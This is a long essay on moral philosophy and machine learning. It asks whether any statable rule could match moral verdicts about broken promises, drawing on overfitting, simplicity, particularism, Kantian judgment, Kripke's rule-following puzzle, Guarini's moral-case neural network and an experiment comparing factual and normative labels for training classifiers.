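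Suppose the friends judge 20 broken promises, and their one-sentence rule matches 18 of the verdicts. Of the two odd verdicts, one comes from the colleague who was still annoyed about her lunch, and the other from somebody who was tired and misheard the story. The friends add an exception for each. They have to word the exceptions in general terms, such as "promises made to a colleague about a meal", so each also covers some cases they haven't judged. Say each covers 5 in every 100 new cases, with no overlap, and the friends' verdicts depart from their usual pattern one time in ten.

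Over 100 new cases, the plain sentence will then match about 90 verdicts, and the version with exceptions will match about 82. The two give the same answers in 90 of the cases, and match 81 verdicts there. In the 10 cases that the exceptions cover, the version with exceptions gives the opposite answer and matches only one verdict, while the plain sentence matches nine.

| | 20 judged cases | 100 new cases, if the odd verdicts were slips | 100 new cases, if they were real exceptions |
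|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sentence | 18 | 90 | 82 |
| With two exceptions | 20 | 82 | 90 |

The last column shows the results if the odd verdicts reflected something the friends care about, such as deceit. The added exceptions then improve the rule as much as they damaged it before. The first column is the same either way, so the friends can't tell from the fit whether the exceptions help or hurt. To find out, they could ask about new cases of the same kinds, much as AI developers take principles extracted from human choices and test them on other choices they had set aside.

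### Overfitting in moral philosophy

In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers argues that moral philosophers run this risk all the time and have no accepted way to guard against it. She compares their work to building scientific models. Biologists may have no exceptionless law of cell membranes, but they have a model they can use to predict what can get into a cell. A moral model, in her sense, predicts whether an act is right or wrong from a description of the case. It does not make the act right or wrong, as a moral law would, and it can be useful even if it is partly false.

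Powers's main example is Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy. Kant held that people must always treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means, a principle that makes no distinction between men and women. Yet he defended the husband's superiority in marriage. Powers does not claim to know how Kant reached this view, but she describes how someone could reach it. The people around him found unequal marriages unremarkable, and he could have made the principle fit their judgment by adding a clause about husbands.

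She finds four faults in a model built like this. The added clause is ad hoc. A modeller willing to add such clauses can fit anything, so the fit is no achievement. The model predicts badly, because the clause implies that unequal pay and unequal standing in public life are acceptable as well. It also doesn't help the modeller spot bad data, because it fits a mistaken judgment as easily as a sound one.

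Whether the model predicts badly depends on what it is supposed to predict. Powers assumes that there are moral facts, and the clause predicts those badly. But most of Kant's neighbours would probably have accepted unequal pay too, so the clause might have predicted their verdicts rather well. Their error was a shared prejudice that, unlike the tired friend's slip, would recur in case after case, so new verdicts from the same people would not have exposed it. Powers grants that overfitting is not the only thing wrong with the model.

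Powers's case against current practice is stronger. Philosophers typically propose a principle, look for a case in which it gives the wrong answer, and revise it. In *Trolley*, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one. In *Bridge*, someone can save the five only by pushing a man into the trolley's path. Philosophers who allow diverting the trolley but forbid pushing the man look for a principle that separates the two cases, then test it on stranger ones. Powers found 25 cases under "trolley problem" in the index of a single book by the philosopher Frances Kamm, many with their own variations. Work on self-defence and moral responsibility proceeds in much the same way. Philosophers can add a clause to their principle for each new case, and some of their verdicts about the cases are probably mistaken.

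Powers doubts that the usual scientific remedies will help much. Scientists hold back some of their data to test the finished model, but she sees no clear way to choose which moral cases to hold back, and philosophers may not have enough good ones to spare. Scientists also compare models and suspect the one that disagrees with most of the others. Moral models, however, agree on the easy cases and differ on the ones people need help with, where following the majority would be absurd. Telling philosophers to use only correct verdicts amounts to telling them to get better at ethics. Powers does accept simplicity as a tiebreaker between models that are otherwise equal in relevant respects.

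Powers proposes that philosophers give priority to cases that a single simple recipe can generate and that call for the same kind of evaluation. "Harm one person to save many" generates both Trolley and Bridge, so a model that handles one should handle the other, and a clear failure is a reason to revise it. In Kamm's *Tractor Case*, a tractor is also heading toward the five, and the diverted trolley hits a person whose body stops the tractor. Powers is not sure that the same recipe generates this case, so if a model gives a bad answer to it, the mistake may be in applying the model to that case.

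This advice is sensible for someone who knows where a model's range ends, but that boundary is less clear than the example suggests. Turning the trolley in the Tractor Case does harm one person to save many, so the recipe arguably covers it. Powers says that she has no exact test for when a recipe is too complex, and that some odd cases may matter for other reasons. One such reason is underdetermination, since odd cases are often the only ones on which rival rules disagree. A philosopher who leaves them out protects her model from unreliable verdicts, but more rival rules will then fit the verdicts that remain. And when a rule is applied on its own, nobody decides that a Tractor Case lies outside its range.

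### How much error to expect

In *Why Health Is Not Special*, the economist Robin Hanson (2002) compares moral principles to a curve drawn through scattered points, where the points are people's intuitions about particular cases. A complicated curve can pass through every point, but a simple one will miss some, and whoever draws it has to treat the misses as errors. The more error one expects in the intuitions, the simpler the principles one should prefer.

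The friends' 20 verdicts can show why. If one verdict in ten is wrong, a correct verdict is nine times as likely as an error. Two of the verdicts are errors if the plain sentence is right, and none are if the version with exceptions is right, so the verdicts are 9 × 9 = 81 times as probable under the longer version. But the friends could have made exceptions of any two of the 20 cases, and there are 190 such pairs. Suppose they initially thought the plain sentence as likely as all 190 two-exception versions together. Each version then began with 1/190 of the plain sentence's probability, and multiplying this by 81 still leaves it less than half as likely as the plain sentence. If only one verdict in a hundred is wrong, the factor is 99 × 99 = 9,801, and the version with exceptions is much more likely than the plain sentence. If three in ten are wrong, the factor is about five, and the version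 with exceptions is very unlikely.

Hanson argued that our intuitions about health care are especially error-prone because they evolved under conditions that no longer hold and serve our own groups in ways we don't notice. He concludes that distrusting intuitions in this way "might, but need not" lead people all the way to a very simple principle such as utilitarianism.

The friends' calculation assumes that errors are scattered. If everyone makes the same mistake, a simple rule can capture it, as "husbands are superior to wives" does. The calculation also needs an expected error rate based on something other than the verdicts. Hanson notes that people with similar intuitions can reach quite different principles because they differ in how much they trust those intuitions and in which principles they found plausible beforehand.

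### Whether simplicity settles the choice

One could try to choose between the friends' sentence and the balancing rule by taking the simpler one, but "simpler" can mean several things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* lists positing fewer entities or causes, having fewer adjustable parameters, making fewer extraneous assumptions, and giving a more unified explanation.

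The balancing rule explains both of the friends' exceptions by a single consideration, so it looks simpler if simplicity means unity. But it looks less simple if we count what people can adjust when they apply it. Someone has to decide how much disappointment equals a broken leg, how to weigh a lender's loss against a borrower's pleasure, and whether the dead can be harmed. The friends' sentence has fewer vague terms, chiefly "serious" and "cause". Counting words doesn't settle which rule is simpler, since anyone can shorten a rule by coining a term, as "grue" shows. The friends have already rejected the simplest candidate, "breaking a promise is wrong".

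Even if people agreed on how to measure simplicity, they would still need a reason to prefer simpler theories. In a book on Ockham's razor (the principle of preferring simpler explanations), Sober takes it as obvious that simple theories are beautiful and easy to understand. For him, the hard problem is why simplicity should bear on what the world is like. One answer comes from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, whose work *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (Forster and Sober, 1994) brought into this debate. Akaike's method takes the best-fitting curve of a given type, measures its fit by the logarithm of the probability it gives the data, and subtracts one for every adjustable parameter. Under certain conditions, the result estimates how well that type of curve will predict new data. This gives a reason to prefer simplicity without assuming that the world itself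 is simple, because each adjustable parameter is another chance to fit an accident in the data.

This is a good reason not to write an exception for every annoyed colleague, but it helps much less with the deathbed promise. Akaike's estimate applies to new data from the same source as the old. For the friends, that would be more lunches and debts, where the two rules nearly always agree. Whether simplicity is a guide to moral truth is a separate question. Using it as a guide to the friends' verdicts would require evidence that their moral sense is itself simple, and four verdicts provide very little. The friends would learn more by judging the deathbed promise. If they call the sale wrong, the balancing rule won't fit that verdict unless its defender counts harm to the dead, though infinitely many other rules will still fit all five verdicts.

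## Whether any statable rule could match moral judgment

The friends' problem so far is that too many rules fit their verdicts. If they kept judging broken promises for years, they might instead find that every rule they write down eventually gets a case wrong. Each failure would call for another clause, perhaps without end. Particularists, who think moral judgment does not rest on general principles, expect something like this. Their opponents, the generalists, think morality is best understood through principles, even if nobody has yet stated them all.

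In one sense a complete rule must exist. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that two acts cannot differ morally without differing in some other way. An all-knowing author could therefore describe every possible act in full and write the correct verdict beside it. *Virtues and rules* argues that even particularists must concede that rules this detailed exist, so they differ from generalists only in degree. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), people on both sides agree that such a list would not count as a moral principle, since much of its detail might be irrelevant and it would explain none of the verdicts. The friends also could not use it, because they need a rule short enough to write down and consult.

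### Dancy's argument from changing reasons

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, set out his position in *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). His main argument has three steps:

1. Any feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against an act in another, or not count at all.
2. If features behave like this, no finite list of them fixes the verdict in every case.
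3. Competent moral judgment therefore does not consist in following principles.

Dancy calls the claim about features *holism* about reasons. He thinks it is true of reasons of every sort, and one of his examples concerns belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the red look is a reason to believe that the thing is blue, and no longer even a weak reason to believe that it is red.

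Having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to give it back to him. But if you then learn that he stole it from the library, Dancy says that you have no reason at all to return it to him. In a more everyday example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the fact that a remark is funny can be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or neither, depending on the company.

Dancy distinguishes reasons from the circumstances that determine whether they count and how strongly. When someone has promised to do something, did not promise under duress, and is able to do it, Dancy counts only the promise as a reason to act. The absence of duress allows the promise to count but is not a further reason. On this account, the friends' two exceptions work in different ways. When the injured stranger needs a lift to hospital, the promise still counts, but the stranger's need counts for more.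 A promise made under threat doesn't count at all.

If Dancy is right, a rule's past success is weak evidence about the next case. Someone who applies the friends' sentence alone checks only for a promise, serious harm and coercion, but some other fact might cancel the promise, as the lie about the daughter did. A thousand good results would show only that few such facts had come up so far. David McNaughton, who developed particularism alongside Dancy, called moral principles "at best useless and at worst a hindrance".

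### Whether reasons really change

W. D. Ross had defended the contrary view of reasons in the work where he discussed the trip to hospital. He listed several *prima facie* duties, including keeping promises, making up for wrongs, returning kindnesses and not harming others. Each counts whenever it applies, although another may outweigh it. Suppose keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for the person promised, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else. Ross thought we should keep the promise, and that only a much greater difference would justify breaking it. He did not say how much greater, because he knew of no general rule for weighing these duties against each other.

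So even if reasons are constant, nobody could decide cases from Ross's list alone. Someone using it would know what to consider but would still have to weigh those considerations.

Ross also noticed that a person who rightly breaks a promise to relieve somebody's distress still feels compunction, and ought to make it up to the person he let down. This suggests that the promise kept its force but was outweighed. The man who missed lunch, for example, owes his colleague an apology. But the neighbour who refuses to pay for the invented daughter's operation owes the liar nothing, so that promise seems to have had no force left, which favours Dancy's holism.

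A defender of constant reasons can reply that we have picked out the wrong feature. On this view, a promise always counts if it was freely given to someone who did not lie to get it, and the neighbour made no such promise. Several philosophers have proposed "whole" reasons of this kind, which include all the circumstances that Dancy keeps separate. A. W. Price worries that if a reason is a large complex of facts, the same reason will seldom occur twice, and it becomes doubtful whether people act for reasons at all. The reply also helps someone writing a rule only if the list of circumstances to add comes to an end, which is the point in dispute.

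In a 2013 paper in the journal *Topoi*, the philosopher Marcello Guarini describes a case in which the reason against killing seems to survive even when killing would save many lives. A large man is stuck in the only way out of a cave, with many people trapped behind him. In one version they can save themselves only by killing him, in another by gravely wounding him, and in a third by asking him to make an effort. Guarini points out that the killing is morally much more like the wounding than like the asking. This would be hard to explain if the need to save many lives had cancelled the reason against killing.

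This is good evidence that some reasons persist when others outweigh them. Dancy can accept it, since he claims only that any reason *could* change and allows that many usually count the same way. In Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*, Garrett Cullity defends a weaker particularism, on which some considerations vary from case to case and others never do. His view seems to fit the examples best. A promise can lose its force, but it is hard to describe a case in which a man's enjoyment of torturing a child is a reason to let him continue. If Cullity is right, a rule against torture is safer to apply alone than a rule about promises.

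### Principles that leave room for exceptions

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that principles are compatible with reasons that change from case to case. The friends' sentence, for example, specifies when a promise matters and when it doesn't. McKeever and Ridge's own example is Kant. As they read him, one short principle determines that making someone happy counts in an act's favour when the happiness is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing.

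Dancy answered that if holism is true, any principles that did hold would be "cosmic accidents". McKeever and Ridge replied that this depends on what goodness is. If goodness were the same thing as pleasure without malice, pleasure would count in some cases and not in others, and it would be no accident that a principle covered them all. They seem to be right that holism alone doesn't rule out a finite rule. A feature's effect might change in two kinds of circumstance or in endlessly many, and no finite set of examples can show that there are endlessly many.

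Particularists usually add that no finite formula leads from the reasons in a case to the overall verdict. Selim Berker objects that this leaves them unable to explain what a reason is. They describe a reason as something that "counts in favour" of an act, but the phrase is only a metaphor unless they can explain how reasons combine.

McKeever and Ridge also argue that principles exist. They say a person with practical wisdom can judge reliably across a full range of new cases, which she could not do unless the relevant considerations were finite and other facts affected them in regular ways. Mark Schroeder thinks they credit wise people with too much. Others regard moral wisdom as a wide-ranging skill that can fail in completely new circumstances. If they are right, the friends may have no reliable verdict in those circumstances for a rule to match.

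Richard Holton builds the possibility of exceptions into the principle itself. On his view, "lying is wrong" is short for "if an act is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong". "That's it" means that no other moral principle, given the facts, supersedes this one. Pekka Väyrynen's hedged principles refer instead to whatever makes a feature matter. If promises matter because people need to rely on commitments that others make freely, then a promise obtained by lying may be an exception for that reason.

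"Breaking a promise is wrong, if that's it" would fit all the friends' verdicts, including the one about the invented daughter, and it would never need another clause. But the treasurer of the second lending club can't tell from the broken promise alone whether "that's it". He has to examine the case and decide whether anything else in it matters, so he is no longer applying the rule alone. A hedged principle can be true and help explain why an act was wrong, even if it can't replace anyone's judgment.

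### McDowell on codifying virtue

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) argued that nobody can reduce a good person's outlook to a set of rules. Kind people pay attention to other people's feelings, but sometimes the important fact is that one person has a right, even though respecting it will upset someone else. Someone who was merely gentle with people's feelings would then do the wrong thing. A kind person therefore needs to be fair as well as gentle in order to see which fact matters. McDowell concluded that the virtues are all parts of a single sensitivity to what situations require. His argument doesn't depend on the idea that the same reason can count for an act in one case and against it in another.

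He takes from Aristotle the idea that the best generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part. However carefully someone writes a code of conduct, they will meet cases where applying it mechanically seems wrong to them. This need not mean they have changed their mind, because no universal formula could have captured what they thought. The friends are in this position when they hear about the invented daughter, since they would hardly say that they used to believe in paying liars.

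McDowell describes a person who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. His concern for his friends and the news that this one is in trouble explain what he did. But he could have dwelt on other facts, such as how much his hosts were looking forward to seeing him. McDowell denies that anyone can fix in advance a ranking of concerns, such as friends in trouble above parties, that would explain the right choice in every predicament life may bring. In his account, the good person sees one fact as *salient*, or standing out from the rest, and acts on it.

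McDowell expects readers to object that a person who judges consistently must be following some formula. He answers with an example from Wittgenstein, in which a man who has been adding 2 correctly reaches 1,000 and continues with 1,004 and 1,008. Nothing the man did or said before then ruled this out, even if he had announced that he was adding 2 each time. McDowell thinks we are right to be confident that people won't do this, but that our confidence rests on shared human responses, not on a formula running in the mind. If this is true even of arithmetic, the lack of a moral formula does not make good people inconsistent.

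The argument removes an objection but doesn't prove that a moral code is impossible. "Add 2" is a usable written rule, even if people need shared responses to understand it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such considerations apply wherever people use concepts, so they show nothing distinctive about morality. McDowell's more direct evidence is that codes keep going wrong, which he thinks is obvious to anyone not prejudiced in their favour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* likewise reports that particularists point to the long search for true moral principles, in which brilliant philosophers have found none that is widely accepted. This lack of agreement is only modest evidence, since philosophers could also disagree because several rules fit the same judgments.

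Even so, if McDowell is right, the people who write a code can keep improving it, but they can't list in advance the cases in which it will fail. Anyone who relies on the code will always need somebody who looks at the cases themselves and can see when a result is wrong.

### Learning a pattern from examples

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith criticised particularism by considering how people learn moral words. A child hears adults call a limited number of acts right or wrong, then applies the words to new acts. The three philosophers argue that this would be impossible if right acts had nothing in common that could be described without moral words, because the child would have nothing to learn from the examples. They conclude that there must be such a pattern, since children do learn the words, and that a particularist who denies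 it can't explain how he learned them himself.

McDowell had already discussed this kind of learning, in which adults show a pupil what to do in a few instances and talk a little about why, and the pupil then copes with new ones. He agreed that this is remarkable, but thought that a hidden formula would only make it harder to understand, since the pupil would have to guess the formula from the same few instances. He proposed that people share a human nature and a way of life, so a few examples can change which similarities they notice. That may explain why two pupils handle new instances in the same way, but it doesn't show that there is no pattern, because acts that strike similar creatures as alike may well have something in common.

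Judgments can follow a pattern that nobody can write down as a rule. Most people can tell that a sentence in their own language is ungrammatical, even when they don't know which rule it breaks. Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral principles. A developer trains such a network by adjusting the numerical strengths of its many connections until its outputs match a set of examples, without having to write a moral rule into it.

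### Guarini's network

Guarini doubted this suggestion in an earlier paper, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010). His network, the Moral Case Classifier, handled stories about two people, Jack and Jill, one of whom kills the other or allows the other to die. The stories drew on six possible motives and eight possible consequences, such as revenge, self-defence and the suffering of many innocent people. He fed each story in one phrase at a time, and the network carried forward its results from the earlier phrases. The target output was 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one. Training worked far better when he supplied target outputs for the unfinished story as well as for the whole, and some networks learned the task only that way.

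In the simulations he analysed in 2013, Guarini trained a network on 59 cases and tested it on 267. Some cases resembled Judith Jarvis Thomson's example of a person who wakes up connected to a violinist, who will die unless he can use the person's kidneys for nine months. Guarini trained the network to classify letting someone die as permissible if this frees a person from an imposed burden, but killing for the same purpose as impermissible. The training set contained four cases of each type, and the test set contained 33 of each. The network classified all 66 of these test cases in line with its training.

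He then tried fragments that had not appeared in training. For "Jack kills Jill" on its own, the output was "impermissible". When he replaced the verb with a meaningless filler, so that Jill did something unspecified to Jack and gained freedom from a burden, the output was "permissible". Killing therefore seemed to push the output toward "impermissible" and freedom from a burden toward "permissible", with killing outweighing freedom from a burden when both were present. This resembles Ross's view, in which duties compete, more than it resembles Dancy's.

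A holist could reply that "killing to escape a burden" works as an indivisible whole, whatever effect its parts have in other cases. To test this, Guarini examined the 24 numbers that represented each case in the network just before the output. By one statistical measure of distance, a case of killing to escape a burden was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, although the network classified it as impermissible. This makes sense if freedom from the burden pushed the case towards permissibility, but it is puzzling if the network treated the case as an indivisible whole. Guarini concludes that the network contained implicit standards, in which each feature always counted in the same direction but with varying strength. He accepts that another measure might give different distances.

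The network generalised to new cases without being given a moral rule, so the ability to learn from examples does not show that the learner has a rule in words. But Guarini could afterwards describe roughly what the features did, so the pattern in this limited set of cases was at least partly statable. Because he had chosen the phrases himself, no unexpected fact, such as a lie about a daughter, could turn up, and particularists rely on such facts. The experiment therefore can't show whether the list of relevant facts is finite.

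The classifier also only classified cases. It did not reason about them or reflect on its outputs. Some people changed their minds about abortion after rape because Thomson persuaded them that it was like disconnecting the violinist. The network's internal numbers contained a comparable similarity between killing and letting die, but the network had no process for using that similarity to revise an output. Guarini suggests that a separate process might use those numbers to make the implicit standards explicit, though it could make mistakes.

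He calls a standard *surveyable* if it is short enough for a person to use as a premise in practical reasoning. If the conditions under which a promise counts are too many to survey, there may be a true principle about promises that nobody can use to decide what to do. A machine could still apply a rule of that length. People could then let the machine decide alone, but they could not check the rule for mistakes by reading it, and would have to judge some of the cases themselves to find out whether it was working.

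### Adam Smith on justice and grammar

Adam Smith thought the answer depends on which virtue the rule is about. He compared the rules of justice to the rules of grammar, and the rules of the other virtues to the advice critics give about elegant writing. The rules of justice are exact, and the others are "loose, vague, and indeterminate". If I owe a man ten pounds, justice requires me to pay him precisely ten pounds, at the time we agreed or when he asks for it. If he nursed me when I was ill and then falls ill himself, gratitude requires something of me, but no general rule settles whether I should nurse him, or for how long. Smith thought a person can learn to write grammatically by following rules, and perhaps to act justly, but that no rules will reliably make him write elegantly.

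Smith allowed exceptions to the rules of justice, provided that people can state them as exactly as the rules. He feared looser exceptions because, in his view, a man who begins to look for subtle exceptions in his own favour, even privately, is often on the way to becoming a villain. On this account, people can largely apply a rule about debts without further judgment, but not a rule about gratitude.

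Promises made under threat are harder to judge by a rule. In the last part of his book, Smith imagined a traveller who promises money to a highwayman to save his own life. As a matter of justice the case is easy, because the robber has no right to force him to pay. But Smith believed most people would still give the promise some weight. A gentleman who promised five pounds and never paid would incur some blame, but he would be wrong to pay a sum that would ruin his family. Smith thought no precise rule could fix the largest sum the traveller should pay, since this depends on the people involved, how solemnly he promised, and even the details of the encounter.

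A court can therefore deal correctly with the robber's claim by applying the rule "nobody may enforce a coerced promise", without judging each robbery afresh. The friends' sentence is about what the person who promised may do, and it allows him to break any coerced promise. If the friends share the opinion Smith describes, they will want to know how much the traveller promised before they agree that he may break his promise.

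## Why applying a rule differs from judging the case

Even if the friends find the right rule about promises, somebody still has to work out what it implies for each new case. Say a member of the lending club promised to help the treasurer move house, then stayed at home because his mother had a migraine. The rule excuses him if keeping the promise would have caused serious harm, so the treasurer has to decide whether leaving his mother alone for the day would have done so.

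### Rules for applying rules

The treasurer could ask for a second rule, such as "harm is serious if it needs medical treatment". He would then have to decide whether two painkillers and a dark room are medical treatment. A third rule defining medical treatment would also contain words he would have to apply.

Immanuel Kant defined judgment as the ability to tell whether something falls under a given rule. He argued that further rules can't replace this ability, because people would need it to apply those rules too. Allison (2001) explains in *Kant's Theory of Taste* that people must at some level simply be able to see that a case is an instance of a rule. Kant thought people can practise this talent but can't be taught it, and he mentioned doctors and lawyers who have learned the theory but can't use it. Dunn, in *Reflections of Reason*, describes a doctor who knows what typhoid is but fails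 to diagnose it in a patient, and a lawyer who understands the difference between homicide and manslaughter but can't tell which the defendant committed.

Kant later distinguished two ways judgment can work. In determinative judgment, a person has a rule and decides whether a case falls under it, as the treasurer does. In reflective judgment, a person has a case and looks for a rule, as the friends did when they wrote their sentence. Allison argues that every ordinary judgment about experience involves some of both. If so, when the treasurer decides that a migraine is a serious harm, he may also be further settling what "serious harm" means.

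A computer can charge interest on every loan that is unpaid after thirty days without using judgment, but only after somebody has decided whether a bounced cheque counts as payment.

The regress shows that rules alone never settle a case, but not that the last step is difficult or amounts to a new moral verdict. The treasurer who sees that a twenty-pound note is money uses judgment in Kant's sense without asking whether it would be wrong to keep it. Dunn (2026) draws a related distinction in Kant's ethics between practical reason, which determines the moral status of types of act, and practical judgment, which picks out a particular act of that type. People can therefore still apply a rule on its own, in the sense that they can classify an act without judging afresh whether it is wrong. Classification is easy to separate from moral judgment for banknotes but harder for words like "serious",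 because someone who asks whether a harm is serious may already be asking whether it is bad enough to excuse a broken promise.

### What fixes the next step

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a more radical doubt, which underlies McDowell's example of the man who has been adding 2 each time but goes from 1,000 to 1,004. In section 201 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein presents the paradox that no rule could determine what to do, because any action could agree with the rule under some interpretation.

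Saul Kripke gave the best-known version of this problem in 1982, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out. Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If so, she should answer 5 to keep using the word as before.

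In his similar puzzle about green and grue, Goodman asked which generalisation the evidence supports. Kripke's sceptic grants the woman full knowledge of her past behaviour and her own mind, and asks which of those facts makes it true that she meant addition. If she mentions a general instruction she learned at school, the sceptic replies that she could have understood it in a deviant way too, which brings back the regress. If she says she was always disposed to answer 125, the sceptic can reply that some numbers are too large for her to have any disposition to add them, and redefine "quus" so that it differs from "plus" only for those numbers. Kripke also objected that meaning concerns what she ought to say, not what she is disposed to say.

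Kripke called the conclusion that words have no meaning "insane and intolerable", and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, he did not endorse the sceptical argument or the solution he constructed for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* notes that he was presenting Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, and that he expected Wittgenstein to disapprove of many of his formulations. Wittgenstein thought that the paradox rested on a misunderstanding. He wrote that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it, and that people show this grasp in what they call following the rule or going against it.

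Philosophers still disagree about what answers the sceptic. Reiland, in *Rule-Following II*, surveys recent attempts and describes rule-following as action that something general seems both to guide and to constrain. But the sceptic's argument gives no reason to trust verdicts on cases more than rules. When the friends call a broken promise "wrong", the sceptic can also ask what fixed the meaning of that word. The argument also doesn't entitle the treasurer to read "coerced" however he likes, since Kripke required any good answer to show why "125" is a justified response and not an arbitrary one.

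If people apply a rule the same way because they share the responses McDowell described, a reader that may not share them, such as a language model given a list of principles, could apply the same words differently.

### An experiment with four invented codes

These arguments don't show whether the extra step changes anyone's answers. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this with rules so simple that the extra step should have made no difference. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each code listed three features, and an item broke the code if it had any of them.

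The researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each code and recruited 3,373 online workers in the United States and Canada. One group reported whether each of the three features was present in an item, without being told about the code. The researchers then applied the code themselves, counting a violation whenever a person had reported at least one feature. Another group read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people in each group labelled every item, which gave 40,000 verdicts per group for each code.

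If 12 of 20 people report a forbidden feature in a photograph of a dog, and 8 of 20 say the dog violates the code, the gap for that photograph is 20 percentage points. For each code, the table gives the average size of the gap regardless of direction, then the net excess of violations among the people who reported features.

| Code | Forbidden features | Average gap | Net excess of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
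| Clothing | high skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt | about 10 points | under 8 points |
| Meals | high sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | about 20 points | 15 to 20 points |
| Pets | large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance | about 20 points | 15 to 20 points |
| Comments | negative remarks about race, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language | about 10 points | under 8 points |

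Under all four codes, people's reports of features implied more violations than people found when they judged violations directly. For example, high sugar was enough for a meal to break one of the codes, but people were less willing to say that a meal broke the code than that it was high in sugar.

The researchers also tested each item separately. The two groups differed significantly on 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, with the other two codes in between. Many items were easy to judge, like a photograph of someone in a suit. Among meals on which at least 20% of the feature reports disagreed, the groups differed significantly on 63%.

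These shares depend on the study's design. The researchers chose items in which at least one forbidden feature was arguably present, so a random set of lunches would probably produce fewer differences. But with only twenty answers on each side, a test of a single item can detect only a large gap, and smaller ones would not show up in these percentages.

### Why the two groups disagreed

Telling people the setting did not make their feature reports match the verdicts of the people who judged violations. Balagopalan and colleagues tested this because the people who judged violations might have known more about the setting, which can change how a feature looks. Bare arms, for example, might seem like high skin exposure in an office but not at a party. The researchers gave a third group this context before asking for feature reports, for instance by saying that the question was whether a meal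 was "healthy and wholesome". The reports still implied significantly different verdicts. For meals and dogs, the added context made no significant difference to the feature reports. For comments, it raised the share of items with a significant gap from about 4% to 10%.

Another possible cause of the gap is that a person reporting features gets three chances to say yes, and a single yes counts as a violation. If people ticked each box by mistake 5% of the time, about 14% of items with none of the features would be counted as violations (1 − 0.95³). This could inflate the gap, but it doesn't explain why the groups also differed on individual features. For 11 of the 12 features, the people who had judged violations were less likely to say that the feature was present.

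This last result bears on Kant's account. The people judging violations classified the items differently, rather than agreeing about the facts and then declining to apply the code. Kant thought classifying was the step that required judgment.

People might also have adjusted the features to match a verdict they had already given. Balagopalan and colleagues discuss research by Keith Holyoak and others, who found that people's reports of the facts in complicated disputes shifted to support the conclusion they were reaching. They also cite a 1970 study by Rita Simon and Linda Mahan, who found that jurors were less likely to convict if they had first estimated how likely it was that the defendant committed the act. The factual question made those jurors more lenient, whereas the factual reports in the code experiment implied harsher results. But Simon and Mahan asked the same jurors both questions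 in sequence, while Balagopalan and colleagues compared different people. When Balagopalan and colleagues varied the order on a sample of items, it did not significantly change how often people found a violation. Asking about "compliance" instead of "violation" made no significant difference either.

They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt. Wrongly calling a dog large is only a factual mistake, but wrongly finding that it violates a code may harm its owner, so people might want stronger evidence before they find a violation. This is plausible, though the results by code don't fit it very well. The gap was smaller for outfits and comments, where the judge can easily imagine the person who would be in trouble, and larger for plates of food. The codes differed in other ways too, so this is only a weak objection. An experiment that varied the penalty for a violation would test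 the idea more directly.

If the suggestion is right, the effect should reverse when a feature excuses someone. Every feature in the four codes counted against an item, but in the friends' sentence, coercion and serious harm count in favour of the person who broke the promise. Friends who give people the benefit of the doubt should be more likely to find coercion when judging whether he did wrong than when filling in a form about what happened. This is a guess, because the experiment didn't test any features that excuse someone.

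### Which answer the rule should follow

Balagopalan and colleagues gave people ready-made rules. The meal policy was not drawn from earlier verdicts on meals, so the gap came from application alone. This also limits what the study can show about rules formed by generalising. Even if a lending club had a perfect rule, the results might depend on whether a clerk records the facts and the treasurer derives the verdict from them, or the members decide together whether somebody broke the rule.

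The researchers treat the direct judgments as the target because they are interested in automated systems meant to reproduce human judgments. They conclude that people can't neatly divide such judgments into finding facts and applying a rule, but they leave open whether it is more correct to establish the facts first or to reach a verdict and then justify it. They point out that courts do not usually ask juries to report factual findings before the verdict, and that US Supreme Court justices vote on the outcome before one of them writes the reasons.

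A school could reasonably prefer the harsher method. If it limited sugar because cooks kept deciding that one more pudding would do no harm, it wanted to remove the benefit of the doubt. Schauer's argument for binding fallible officials would support that choice. The argument is weaker if the school wants a rule that reproduces what sensible cooks would decide, because the feature reports predict those decisions badly.

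### Models trained on facts or on verdicts

The difference matters in machine learning because factual labels are cheap and developers can reuse them. Balagopalan and colleagues strongly suspect that developers routinely use only factual labels to train systems that judge violations, but companies disclose too little about their methods for anyone to confirm this.

To measure the effect, the researchers trained models on each set of labels and tested them on held-out items. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the verdict of people who had judged violations directly. Models trained on feature reports were less accurate under all four codes and wrongly flagged more items as violations. Accuracy fell about as much as it did when the researchers corrupted 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarded 50% to 95% of the training data.

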